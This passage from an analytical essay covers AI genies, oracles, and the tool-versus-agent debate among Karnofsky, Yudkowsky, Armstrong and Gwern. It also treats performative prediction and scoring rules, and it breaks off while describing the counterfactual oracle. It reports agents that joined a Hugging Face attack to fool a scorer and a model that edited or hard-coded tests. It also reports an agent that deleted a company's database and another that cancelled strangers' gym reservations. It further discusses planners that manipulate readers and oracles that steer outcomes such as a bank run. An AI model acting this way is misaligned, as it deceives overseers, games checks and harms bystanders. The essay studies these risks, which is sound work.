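People disagree about how much the model must contain. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry on what Bostrom calls genies, recommends tasks that a machine can finish with limited effort, in a limited region of space and time. A description of "cure cancer" that rules out killing the patients might be much shorter than a description of everything people value. In the discussion below the entry, a defender of this approach says a cautious genie could make a burrito without predicting what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. It would avoid unnecessary side effects and report any large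 ones it expected, so that people could check them.

A critic in the same discussion doubts that this is easier, because he sees little hope of defining harm without predicting what the user would call harm. He is also less worried about wrong predictions. He argues that a genie that predicts what its user would say may get details wrong, but is unlikely to predict that the user would order his own death. The defender answers that a strong search might find a proposal that the user would approve by mistake, and that this proposal could kill him even if the genie predicted his approval correctly.

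Both positions seem partly right. Limited tasks involve fewer values, but somebody still needs values to decide which side effects are unnecessary. A vaccination campaign that changed nothing else, for example, would have to leave hospitals as full as before.

Russell's proposal supplies a reason for following people's wishes. In what he calls an assistance game, the machine's only aim is to satisfy a person's preferences, but it starts out uncertain about what they are. It treats commands, choices and even inaction as evidence. One consequence is that it has some reason to let people stop it. Suppose an action would be worth $u$ to the person, doing nothing would be worth zero, and the machine doesn't know $u$. If it asks first, and the person allows only good actions, the expected value is

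$$E[\max(u,0)]\ \ge\ \max(E[u],0).$$

If $u$ is equally likely to be 10 or −6, acting at once is worth 2 on average, and asking is worth 5.

The advantage disappears when the machine is certain of $u$, and it may reverse when the person judges badly. Russell acknowledges that people's behavior is poor evidence of their preferences. A machine that watched someone lose at chess and assumed the player was perfectly rational might conclude that the player wanted to lose.

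### What a preview cannot show

Bostrom's genie with a preview describes its plan and waits for approval before acting. That would have saved the mother, because nobody would approve a plan after reading that the gas main would explode.

Subtler failures are harder to catch with a preview, because a large plan has far more effects than anyone can read about and the genie must choose which ones to mention. *Superintelligence 15* points out that if the genie is trying to please people and knows they would hate some detail, it will already have dropped the plan. If it has no idea that they would mind, it has no reason to mention the detail. The preview helps when the genie suspects that something might bother people but isn't sure.

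If the genie scores higher when people approve of its plans, it will search for the best-scoring descriptions as well as the best-scoring plans. A reassuring description of a bad plan may then score higher than an honest description of a decent one. Arbital lists as an open problem how an AI could explain its plans without also maximizing the listener's approval.

Bostrom also suggests in *Superintelligence* that a genie could work in stages and stop after each one so that people can review real results instead of predicted ones. This works well for harms that show up early and can still be undone, but not for a vaccine that causes illness after twenty years. Reviews also take time, and someone trying to keep up with a competitor will be tempted to skip them.

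### When people are the genie's hands

An oracle only answers questions, but it raises the same problem when the answer is a plan. If health officials ask it "How do we get reported cases to zero by June?", it has to choose one plan from a vast number by some criterion. (Whether an oracle needs goals of its own to produce plans is a separate question.) When the officials carry out the plan, they do what a genie would have done with its own machinery, and whatever the criterion omitted is at as much risk as it would be with a genie.

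The people carrying out the plan still provide some protection. If the plan were to close the laboratories, they would reject it. But if it moved nurses from routine measles vaccination to the epidemic, they might well carry it out, and measles could return two years later. People stop a plan when they can see what is wrong with it, but a plan from a superintelligent planner may have hundreds of steps that each look sensible.

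In a 1964 passage reproduced in The Marginalian (2019), Wiener also worries about handing decisions to a machine when people have to choose their questions beforehand and don't fully understand how it reaches its answers. Unlike Midas, an official can ask a follow-up question, but has a reason to do so only if something in the first answer looks wrong.

### Oracle, genie and sovereign compared

The table follows the comparison of the three types in *From Superinelligence*, with the point about plans added.

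| | Oracle | Genie | Sovereign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits that still apply | Confinement and modest motives, both in full | Both in part, plus previews and reviews between stages | Hardly any, apart from pressure from other agents; perhaps a preview before launch |
| Human values it must hold | Fewest for factual questions, more for plans | Enough to grasp what a command intends | The most, and correct at the first attempt |
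| Power the operator gains | Great, possibly decisive | Great, possibly decisive | Great for whoever sets its aims, but an operator cannot hijack it later |
| Protection against foolish use | Little | Little | Possibly some, because it need not obey foolish orders |

From left to right, people give up more control and rely more on the machine's values. Bostrom considers oracles and genies that refuse a request when they foresee disaster. Such refusals would improve the bottom row, but a machine can't recognize a disaster unless it has some of the values these designs were supposed to do without.

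Arbital adds that a genie's users face a new temptation every time they give it an order, while people building a sovereign are tempted mainly during its construction. Yudkowsky still regards genies as the easier project. Arbital estimates that building a genie instead of a sovereign might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". But Yudkowsky advises people to think about sovereigns first, because the problems are easier to overlook when the machine's tasks are small.

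### What a sovereign would be told to want

If a sovereign will act for a long time without orders, somebody has to decide what it should aim at. A list of present-day values would preserve the mistakes in them. In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, in which the machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought more clearly and had more time to develop together. It would act where those wishes agree and hold back where they conflict.

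Suppose a man wants to be left alone because he falsely believes that a vaccine contains poison. If he knew the truth, he would want the injection, and the extrapolation uses that corrected wish. According to a member of the *Superintelligence 15* reading group, the method is attractive because it takes everyone into account and might work even if the machine's creators are wrong about human values.

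People might object because the man in this example says no, and a machine claims to know that a better-informed version of him would say yes. He can't independently check this, and neither can anyone else if the extrapolation covers billions of people over many years of imagined reflection. People's improved wishes may also have little in common. Another member of the reading group complained that the phrase "human values" hides enormous differences of culture and ideology.

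Russell raises related problems about any machine that tries to serve human preferences. Preferences change over a lifetime, so it is unclear whether the machine should serve the person of 2022 or the person of 2035. Some people have evil preferences. A machine could also gradually mold what people want into something easier to satisfy, which would raise its score without making anyone better off by their present standards. Coherent extrapolated volition roughly describes a good answer, but it doesn't include a method for computing one.

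### Whether language models have already solved the problem

Chatbots now answer no when asked whether blowing up a building is a good way to rescue someone inside. This looks like a serious objection to the older arguments about wishes. Much earlier, in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), the computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed Bostrom's view that making a machine behave ethically is an especially difficult problem.

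Yudkowsky replied in a note added to his essay in May 2024 that he had never claimed a superintelligence would be unable to understand or predict human values. His point was about how much has to go into the machine's goals. On this view, a chatbot's good answer shows that it has a model of human values, but not that this model guides its actions.

The reply is sound, but the objection still removes part of the difficulty. Designers don't have to write out an entire morality by hand if a system has already learned a usable model of one from human writing. They still have to make the system act on that model, including when it could score higher by going against it.

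The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests that this does not happen automatically. METR found that agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task and still took part, many of them hoping to fool a scorer. OpenAI had set the test to measure hacking skill, and an agent that passes by fooling the scorer defeats that purpose. The reward hacking that Wang and colleagues studied in 2025 is an earlier example.

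In *AIs as Modern Genies*, a second essay from 2026, Schneier and Raghavan draw a different lesson. They claim that AI cannot yet grasp the unstated context that makes a request sensible. But in the Hugging Face attack, one of the essay's three cases, the agents recognized that they were out of bounds, which fits poorly with that claim.

Schneier and Raghavan give little detail about their other two cases. In April 2026, an agent ran into a problem during a routine task at a company and deleted the company's database and its backups. In another case, reported in August, an agent got its user into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. The gym class is the clearer example of a granted wish, since the user got a place and strangers lost theirs. Deleting the database may have been a simple mistake, and Schneier and Raghavan exclude ordinary failure from what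 they call genie behavior.

Three incidents can't show how often such things happen. To find out, Schneier and Raghavan propose a "genie coefficient", which would measure the gap between what a user asked for and what the AI did, as a reasonable person would judge it. The name is a pun on the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. Testers would give agents real tools, tempting shortcuts and some tasks that nobody could complete honestly. They would weight each failure by the harm it would cause and count unnecessary caution as a failure too, because otherwise an agent that refused every request would get a perfect score.

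They would also run the same model with different amounts of freedom. The software around a model determines which tools it can use and when it must check back, so the same model could be a reckless genie in one product and a harmless one in another. The essay recommends testing in an isolated copy of a real system. One commenter objected that the isolation may fail, and cited the Hugging Face attack, which began as such a test.

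## Whether an advisor can be kept from having goals and taking action

A genie can both search for plans and carry them out, so a cautious designer might build only the search. Holden Karnofsky proposed roughly this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He was then co-head of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and was explaining why GiveWell would not recommend donating to the institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One of his complaints was that the institute ignored the difference between tools and agents.

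### Google Maps as a model for AI

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes on things like distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. Google Maps plans routes far better than Karnofsky does, but it has no reason to trick him, because nothing in the program depends on whether he takes its advice.

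His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A program that plans has one step that calculates which action would do best by some measure, given a fixed set of data, and another step that does something with the result.
2. Programmers can write the second step so that it displays the result instead of acting on it.
3. A program written that way contains no instruction to bring anything about in the world, so it has no reason to deceive anyone.
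4. Nearly all existing software can run this way, including software that beats people at particular tasks.
5. So people can probably build general AI this way too. It would be much safer than an agent, and it is what they should expect by default.

Karnofsky was not highly confident that general intelligence would divide so neatly into steps. He also accepted that a tool could misread a question and rank the wrong option first. If a tool needed more data, it would report what it needed and why, and people would decide whether to collect it. He distinguished such a tool from an oracle in a box, which people confine because it might want to get out.

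The idea of a tool appealed to Karnofsky largely because people could test it. He thought the chance of disaster would exceed 90% if a team switched on an all-powerful agent because experts had checked a proof of its good intentions, since complex plans usually fail without feedback. People can try a tool's advice on small matters for years before they rely on it for large ones.

### What ranking plans already requires

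Yudkowsky answered a few weeks later. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, did not say that such a system was impossible or even a bad idea. He said that it would need the same kind of safety work as an agent. As premises and a conclusion, his argument is:

1. In an open world, no program can examine every plan, so it needs clever methods to find good ones, and what it finds depends on those methods as well as on the scoring rule.
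2. People can't check many of the best plans for themselves, so the program has to explain them.
3. To explain a plan well, the program has to predict what its users will understand and do after they read the explanation.
4. A program that chooses its words by their predicted effects is acting on the world through its readers, and a faulty rule for scoring those effects can do harm.
5. So telling a program to make suggestions and do nothing else leaves most of the safety problem unsolved.

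He used Rubik's Cube to illustrate how hard the search is. Anyone can check exactly what a sequence of moves does to the cube, yet researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves every position in at most 20. An open-ended problem like ending an epidemic has far more possible plans, and nobody can check exactly what each one would do.

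Explanation is hard for a related reason. If a chess computer recommends moving a pawn, its full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence for a cancer-curing protein, people may be unable to confirm even that the protein folds as predicted. Designers will therefore want to reward the planner for giving explanations people understand. Yudkowsky used a commenter's example to show what could follow. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the planner replies, with 99.999% confidence, that he will soon die of it whatever he does. He takes his own life in despair, which makes the prediction accurate and ends the disease without any treatment costs.

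Other scoring rules also have faults. If the planner scores only the result, it may tell people something false that leads them to produce a high-scoring result. If it scores their happiness, persuading them to take drugs can raise the score.

The disagreement comes down to how the message gets written. In Karnofsky's design, the planner finds the best plan $a^*$ and a fixed function $f$ turns it into a message, $m=f(a^*)$. Yudkowsky expected that designers would end up needing something closer to

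$$m^*=\arg\max_m \sum_o P(o\mid m)\,C(o),$$

where $C$ scores the outcome of showing someone the message. This is the formula for a genie with a message in place of an action.

Karnofsky's argument is strongest when a fixed display is good enough, such as a map that shows a driver the route. Yudkowsky's is strongest for plans with so many effects that somebody or something has to decide which ones to mention.

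### The argument over the printout

In the comments, Karnofsky tried to make his proposal precise using AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Programmers would compute AIXI's best policy but write no code to carry it out. A fixed program would print the policy in readable form, and another would answer questions about the policy's effects. The programmers would keep adjusting the goal until the policy looked safe.

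Yudkowsky replied that there would be nothing readable to print. AIXI predicts its next input by combining an enormous number of programs. Each may represent the world in its own way, so they have no shared representation of a hospital or a person. AIXI's plan is a string of output signals. Karnofsky answered that Google Maps doesn't think like a person either, yet its developers built an interface that people understand. Yudkowsky countered with the winner of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films. The winner blended 107 algorithms, which makes it hard to say why it recommends anything. Karnofsky guessed that the people who built it had good ways of finding out, and the exchange mostly ended there.

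Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagreed less than it seemed. Yudkowsky accepted that someone might build a superhuman planner with readable thoughts, though he expected it to be hard. Karnofsky had already acknowledged in 2011 that even a perfect tool would be very dangerous in the hands of a greedy or malicious user.

Language models, which neither Karnofsky nor Yudkowsky was discussing, fit both of their descriptions badly. A model trained only to predict text outputs each word because it is likely, regardless of its effect on the reader, which is close to Karnofsky's tool. But it has no separate display step to inspect. And when developers train it further on people's ratings, they select for words that have a certain effect on readers, which is what Yudkowsky worried about.

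### A tool that recommends making it an agent

Armstrong (2014), in *Tools want to become agents*, described another problem that would remain even if the display never misled anyone. Suppose officials ask a tool for the best plan to end an epidemic with the resources they have. Those resources include the tool itself, which may well be the most capable of them, so a very good plan is to let it run the campaign. Armstrong thought that putting the tool in charge would be the best plan for almost any goal, and a better one as the tool got smarter.

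The logic doesn't require the tool to want anything. Let $A$ be the plans that people carry out by themselves, $B$ the plans in which the AI also acts, and $S(a)$ the score of plan $a$. Then

$$\max_{a\in A\cup B} S(a)\ \ge\ \max_{a\in A} S(a),$$

because extra options can't lower the best available score. If the AI is faster or more skilled than the people, the best plan will usually come from $B$.

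If the tool prints "Give me control of the vaccine supply", the officials can say no. Armstrong was more concerned about plans that would give the tool that control without making it explicit. For example, a plan might copy part of the tool's software into an ordering system, or have officials consult the tool every hour and always do what it says.

One commenter objected that a tool asked to do something limited and then stop would not create an agent, because the agent wouldn't stop, just as Google Maps doesn't give directions to Timbuktu when someone asks for the way to Tunbridge Wells. Armstrong answered that a tool can stop after suggesting a plan, and that plan can still turn it into an agent. He seems right, but designers could exclude at least the obvious plans of this kind from the search. Armstrong conceded that he had shown the result only for a toy case, and that the real question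 was how far it generalizes.

Another commenter asked how anyone would stop people from repeatedly making a tool a little more like an agent because each step seemed like a good idea at the time. This concern was a better guide to the next decade than the argument about what the tool would recommend.

### Why acting pays

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people would take those steps because agents will beat tools. According to Gwern, agents are worth more economically, and acting makes them more intelligent.

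The economic claim is partly about speed. If people take up a fraction $h$ of the time a process needs, even an infinitely fast machine can speed up the process by a factor of at most $1/h$. A stock-trading program that spends half its time waiting for a person can therefore never become more than twice as fast, and its competitors will trade without waiting for a person. The claim is also about what customers want to buy. Most people who ask for directions want to get to their destination and would rather not drive at all.

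People can also become the weak part of a human-computer team. In "advanced chess", where a human and a computer play together, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, the humans mostly picked among moves the computer suggested. By about 2007, players increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

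The claim about intelligence starts from the fact that some data are more informative than others. Suppose a researcher wants to find the lowest dose at which a drug works, to within a thousandth of the possible range. She needs about a thousand tests if somebody else picks the doses at random, but about ten if she picks each dose herself, always halfway between the highest dose known to fail and the lowest known to work. On simple problems like this one, choosing the data can cut the number of examples needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ from around $1/\varepsilon$ to around $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

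Gwern also points to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which learned to predict the moves in a fixed collection of human games and then played against itself. Self-play took it from professional level to well beyond any human, partly because it reached positions that never appeared in the human games.

Gwern's short proof that agents can't be worse than tools resembles Armstrong's argument. An agent can always choose only to answer, so it can match any tool and sometimes beat it. Gwern acknowledges that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof also concerns only performance, and an agent that performs better may still be worse overall.

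Gwern uses "acting" broadly in this essay, counting a network's choices of which part of a photograph to examine closely and how long to compute as actions. Both choices improve performance, but a system, including Karnofsky's tool, could make them and still do nothing in the world except display an answer. A tool does give up choosing which experiments to run and which data to collect, but it can still suggest them. It then loses mostly time, which makes the second claim closer to the first.

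### Whether prediction on fixed data does most of the work

The way the first successful chatbots were built seems to count against Gwern's argument. Nearly all the computing power used to train a system like GPT-3.5 went into predicting the next word in a fixed body of text. Comparatively light training then taught the predictor to hold a conversation. On this view, most of the intelligence comes from a passive predictor, and agents are a thin layer on top. Tools and agents would then do different jobs instead of competing.

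Researchers have since tested part of this by asking what reinforcement learning adds. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. For reasoning problems the reward can be automatic, such as one point for a correct answer. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this kind of training on mathematics, programming and problems with images. They counted a problem as solved if any of $k$ attempts was right. If a model has a chance $p$ of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is

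$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

The models trained by reinforcement did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Reinforcement had apparently made the models more reliable at what they could already do, but had also made them lose some solutions they used to find occasionally. Learning from a stronger model's answers, by contrast, did add new abilities. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) similarly reports that models lost more solvable questions through reinforcement than they gained. A review, *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), concludes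 that the limits of the original model mostly still hold.

A model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, and this becomes more likely the more attempts it gets. When *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) required both the reasoning and the answer to be correct, reinforcement helped at every number of attempts. That would account for much of the result Yue and colleagues reported, though they had checked some of the reasoning by hand. Among the hardest elementary problems each model solved, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 from the original model and 23 of 25 from the trained model. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement can also combine simple skills into long chains of reasoning that the original model never produced.

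These results concern models that think and then answer, but Gwern's claim is about systems that act. Zhai and Shao (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, varied both the number of attempts and the number of rounds in which a model could use tools and see what happened. As the number of attempts grew, the trained agent pulled further ahead of the original model, whereas trained models in the earlier studies fell behind. The gain came on tasks that required combining several steps in a way the original model couldn't manage alone. This supports Gwern's claim, but it is one study, and more studies have found the opposite.

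Even if reinforcement learning only made models more reliable, that would matter a great deal for agents. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a hundred steps without error about 37% of the time, and raising the rate to 99.9% per step increases that to about 90%. A chatbot that gives one good answer in 256 is useful if somebody can pick out the good one, but an agent that deletes the wrong database can't undo the mistake by trying again.

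Learning to predict fixed data probably accounts for a large share of what these systems can do, and reinforcement learning seems to provide much of the reliability they need to work unsupervised. Neither point weakens Gwern's economic claim much. If an agent is only a small addition to a predictor, anyone with a good predictor can cheaply turn it into an agent.

### How chatbots became agents

*Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) is a published exchange about a powerful predictor that only reports what it calculates. Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers who built Skype, pointed out that somebody could attach a trivial "master" program that repeatedly asks the predictor what to do next and then does it. For example, the program could ask which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps doesn't drive your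 car unless you manage to connect the car to it, which he considered "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

Language models now take actions as well as give advice. A model's text can include a request to search the web or run a program. Ordinary software carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again. This loop, which is more or less Tallinn's master program, repeats until the model writes that it has finished. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this loop of reasoning and tool use as the main difference between agents and earlier language models, which had to answer from what they already contained.

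In April 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the LessWrong post *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing generative AI. But it argued that Gwern was winning, since people were already turning chatbots into agents as fast as they could. A commenter on the same post on the EA Forum thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because AI had become more general than the people who expected tools had predicted, but was still "extremely non-agentic".

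That last description soon became outdated. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, collects statements from 2025. In January, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year. Microsoft devoted its developer conference to the "age of AI agents", and Google announced agents that could watch a person do a task once and then handle similar tasks. In July, two OpenAI researchers boasted that they had used their newest agent to train a better version of itself.

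Companies have an interest in making such announcements, so measurements are better evidence. METR rates tasks by how long they would take a skilled human, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this length at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023. For two models from 2025, it was 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 214 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, added to its chart in May 2026, METR reports at least 16 hours, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks.

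These numbers are how long the work takes a human, and an agent may need far less or more time. They also come from tasks that a computer can score. But a system that can do a day or two of a programmer's work without human help is hard to describe as a tool like Google Maps.

The supplement also claims that training for effectiveness tends to produce drive whether or not anyone wants it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values directly or by changing the tests, although Anthropic had not asked it to cheat. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, mostly to learn how to fool a scorer, are a later and larger example. In both cases the aim appears to have come from the task. This suggests that developers can't keep aims out of a system just by not writing any in, though it doesn't show that the models had goals that lasted from one task to the next.

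Karnofsky was right that calculating and acting can be separate, since the same model can answer a question in one product and run programs in another. But people wanted to combine them sooner than he expected. Gwern's prediction that economic pressure would favor agents over tools has been the most accurate. Armstrong described a tool that might recommend being turned into an agent, but developers chose to build agents without needing that recommendation.

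### Proposals to permit only tools

If people turn tools into agents because it is profitable, keeping AI in the role of advisor is partly a question of law. Karnofsky made a similar point in 2012. He thought that if reckless people were going to race to build agents, the remedy was security measures to stop them. A theory of safe agents would not help much, he argued, because someone who ignored ordinary caution would ignore the theory too.

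The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that governments prevent companies from building AI that is at once highly autonomous, general and intelligent. Companies could still build powerful tools that lacked at least one of the three. Governments would enforce this partly by limiting computing power and imposing stricter legal liability for the most dangerous combinations. The best-known technical proposal is Scientist AI, a predictor designed to have no stake in what happens. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) is more optimistic about markets. As Gwern describes it, Drexler argues that narrow tools will outcompete agents economically despite the agents' advantages.

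Critics have reason to doubt that a ban on agents would hold. Whoever broke it would gain the most, and Gwern expects armies as well as companies to feel pressure to do so. Breaking it might also be easy. If the dangerous part is a short program that calls a predictor in a loop, anyone who has downloaded a capable predictor can write that part themselves. Some critics add that a ban could make the eventual agents more dangerous, because developers would keep improving tools that plan and forecast, and the first agent built despite the ban could use all of them immediately.

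Regulators would also need a definition of "agent". Commenters on Armstrong's essay couldn't agree on whether ordinary machines are agents. One was sure that a driverless car is, another thought that a robot vacuum cleaner isn't, and a third compared a high-speed trading program to a shotgun rigged to fire when someone opens a door. It might be better to regulate particular powers, such as spending money or running code on other people's computers without approval, than to base a law on whether a system is an agent.

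Societies forbid many profitable things, so they could restrict agents even if agents are profitable. Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents in some areas. The commercial pressure to remove people also depends on how much time their approval takes. If approval takes up a fraction $h$ of a process, removing it makes the process faster by a factor of $1/(1-h)$. In a 300-day vaccine program where officials spend three days reading the oracle's advice and deciding what to do, removing them would save about 1% of the time. A rule that kept people in charge there would barely slow the program, and many countries already require officials to approve a vaccine. In computer security, where an attack can be over in minutes, the same rule could keep the defender from responding in time, and companies are already using agents there.

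## Predictions that change what they predict

Even an oracle that nobody turns into an agent affects the world through its answers, and some answers change what they predict. If a trusted oracle announces that a bank is about to fail, depositors may rush to withdraw their money, and the bank may then fail because of the announcement. A prediction that comes true because people heard it is called self-fulfilling. Other predictions are self-defeating, such as a forecast of heavy traffic that sends drivers down other roads.

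Machine-learning researchers call both kinds performative predictions. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces the term to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as "I promise", changes the world instead of describing it. Another review, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), claims that the effect occurs whenever a model's prediction concerns people. That is probably too broad, since a forecast changes nothing if nobody acts on it, but people consult an advisor because they intend to act on its advice.

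### How scoring rules reward honesty

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. An employer could use the score to pay a human forecaster, and a developer could use it to train an AI. The rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

Squared error is a strictly proper rule in which lower scores are better. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is $q$ and the forecaster reports $p$, the expected squared error is

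$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The second term measures how unpredictable the event is, which the forecaster normally cannot change. The first term is zero when $p=q$, so an honest forecast has the lowest expected error. If the chance of rain is 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected error of 0.21, while an overconfident forecast of 100% has an expected error of 0.30.

Another strictly proper rule, the logarithmic rule, scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Developers use the same rule, with its sign reversed, when they train language models to predict text.

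These results assume that the forecast does not affect the event. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, trace an explicit statement of the assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy. Without it, the true probability depends on the forecast. Write it as $f(p)$, and the expected error becomes

$$(p-f(p))^2+f(p)\,(1-f(p)).$$

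The forecaster can now do well either by reporting the right probability or by making the event easier to predict.

### The bank run

Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the oracle publishes a forecast of failure below 30%. If the forecast is 30% or higher, depositors panic and the chance of failure is 99%. Forecasts of 5% and 99% are then both correct once the oracle has announced them. These self-consistent forecasts are fixed points, where $f(p)=p$ and $f(p)$ is the chance of failure after the oracle announces $p$.

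The first term of the error is zero for both forecasts, so the error comes only from the unpredictability of the event. It is $0.05\times0.95=0.0475$ for the 5% forecast and $0.99\times0.01=0.0099$ for the 99% forecast. An advisor that maximizes its accuracy therefore gives the 99% forecast, which ruins the bank by causing the run.

The advisor has not lied to anyone. Its forecast was right, and someone who compared its record with a more cautious rival's would conclude that it was the better forecaster. It is also indifferent to whether the bank fails, because squared error rewards certainty whether the outcome is good or bad. If a calming forecast could lower the chance of failure to 0.1%, the advisor would announce that instead, because the expected error would be only about 0.001.

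In this example the best-scoring forecast is at least honest. That is only because small changes in the forecast make no difference to depositors, who react all at once at 30%. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use a bank whose depositors respond gradually:

$$f(p)=p-\tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

The self-consistent forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. An honest forecast of 90% has an expected squared error of 0.09. If the advisor instead announces that a run is certain, the chance of a run rises to 94.6% and the expected error falls to 0.054, so the advisor does better by exaggerating. The logarithmic rule would deter it from claiming certainty, because that forecast would score infinitely badly if there was no run, but the rule would still reward an exaggerated forecast of about 97%.

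Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is the usual case. For any strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations where only one forecast is self-consistent but a different one scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. They also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes each, and the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10. The cases were simple linear ones, so this result is weak evidence about real forecasts.

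A better scoring rule can only partly solve this. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that keep the best-scoring forecast as close to self-consistent as anyone likes, if there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. But such a rule might have to pay a human forecaster millions of dollars for accuracy near one probability and a few cents near another. It also favors either the highest or the lowest self-consistent forecast, so it might still favor the bank run. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee that the best-scoring forecast is that close to self-consistent.

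*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to the model. For example, a court could order a financial institution to hand over documents that show whether it misreported an economic figure. With audits, a simple class of scoring rules removes the incentive to manipulate. But an audit that checked only for false forecasts would clear the advisor in the first bank example, because a 99% forecast is true once depositors have heard it.

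### Whether training produces an advisor that steers

All this assumes that the advisor chooses its forecast by considering the forecast's effects. Training a model on old records may not produce such an advisor. The model's answers can't change the records, so training never rewards it for influencing anything.

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways it could happen anyway. A model might search through possible forecasts and pick the one with the best expected score, either by design or as a result of training. Developers or customers might keep whichever of several models scored best in use, which favors models that make their own forecasts come true. A model trained only on history might still optimize for accuracy in a setting where it can account for its own effect on the outcome. Or developers might build powerful models by some method other than small, step-by-step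 corrections. The second route requires no planning by the model, and ordinary commercial competition might be enough to cause it.

Perdomo and colleagues, who introduced the term "performative prediction" to machine learning in 2020, distinguished two things a developer might end up with. A performatively optimal forecast scores best when its own influence counts:

$$p_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_p S(p,f(p)),$$

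where $S(p,q)$ is the expected score of forecast $p$ when the true probability is $q$. A performatively stable forecast scores best given the world that it has itself produced:

$$p_{\text{st}}=\arg\max_p S(p,f(p_{\text{st}})).$$

With a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the self-consistent ones. One way to reach them is to publish a forecast, see what happens, retrain on the result and repeat. Each round treats the latest outcomes as fixed, so the procedure never rewards a forecast for the outcomes it causes.

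In the example with gradual depositors, a first forecast of 50% produces a 47.6% chance of a run. The next forecast is therefore 47.6%, and later ones sink towards 10%. A first forecast of 70% produces a 71.8% chance, and later forecasts climb towards 90%. The retrained advisor is honest and has no reason to prefer a run, but the bank's chance of survival depends on the first forecast. Even a predictor with no stake in the outcome, such as Scientist AI, needs a way to choose between several self-consistent forecasts.

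A retrained model also learns from data that earlier forecasts have distorted. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies models whose predictions affect the people they learn from, the wider population, or both. For instance, an app might learn from its existing users and then make predictions about new ones. In the worst case, the existing users fulfill the predictions, which makes the model look accurate, while the wider population does the opposite. The more a model changes the world, the less it can learn from the world. The paper illustrates these results with real data on a program that used predictions to assign people to job training.

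### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed to pay an oracle for accuracy only when nobody reads its answer. It works like this:

1. People ask a question that an automatic system will later be able to check, such as a company's profit next quarter.
2. The oracle gives its answer without knowing whether anyone will see it.
3. Usually, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
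4. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone. It waits for the true result, compares the two and rewards the oracle. Armstrong and O'Rorke call this an erasure.

The reward is

$$R=I_E\,S(F,o),$$

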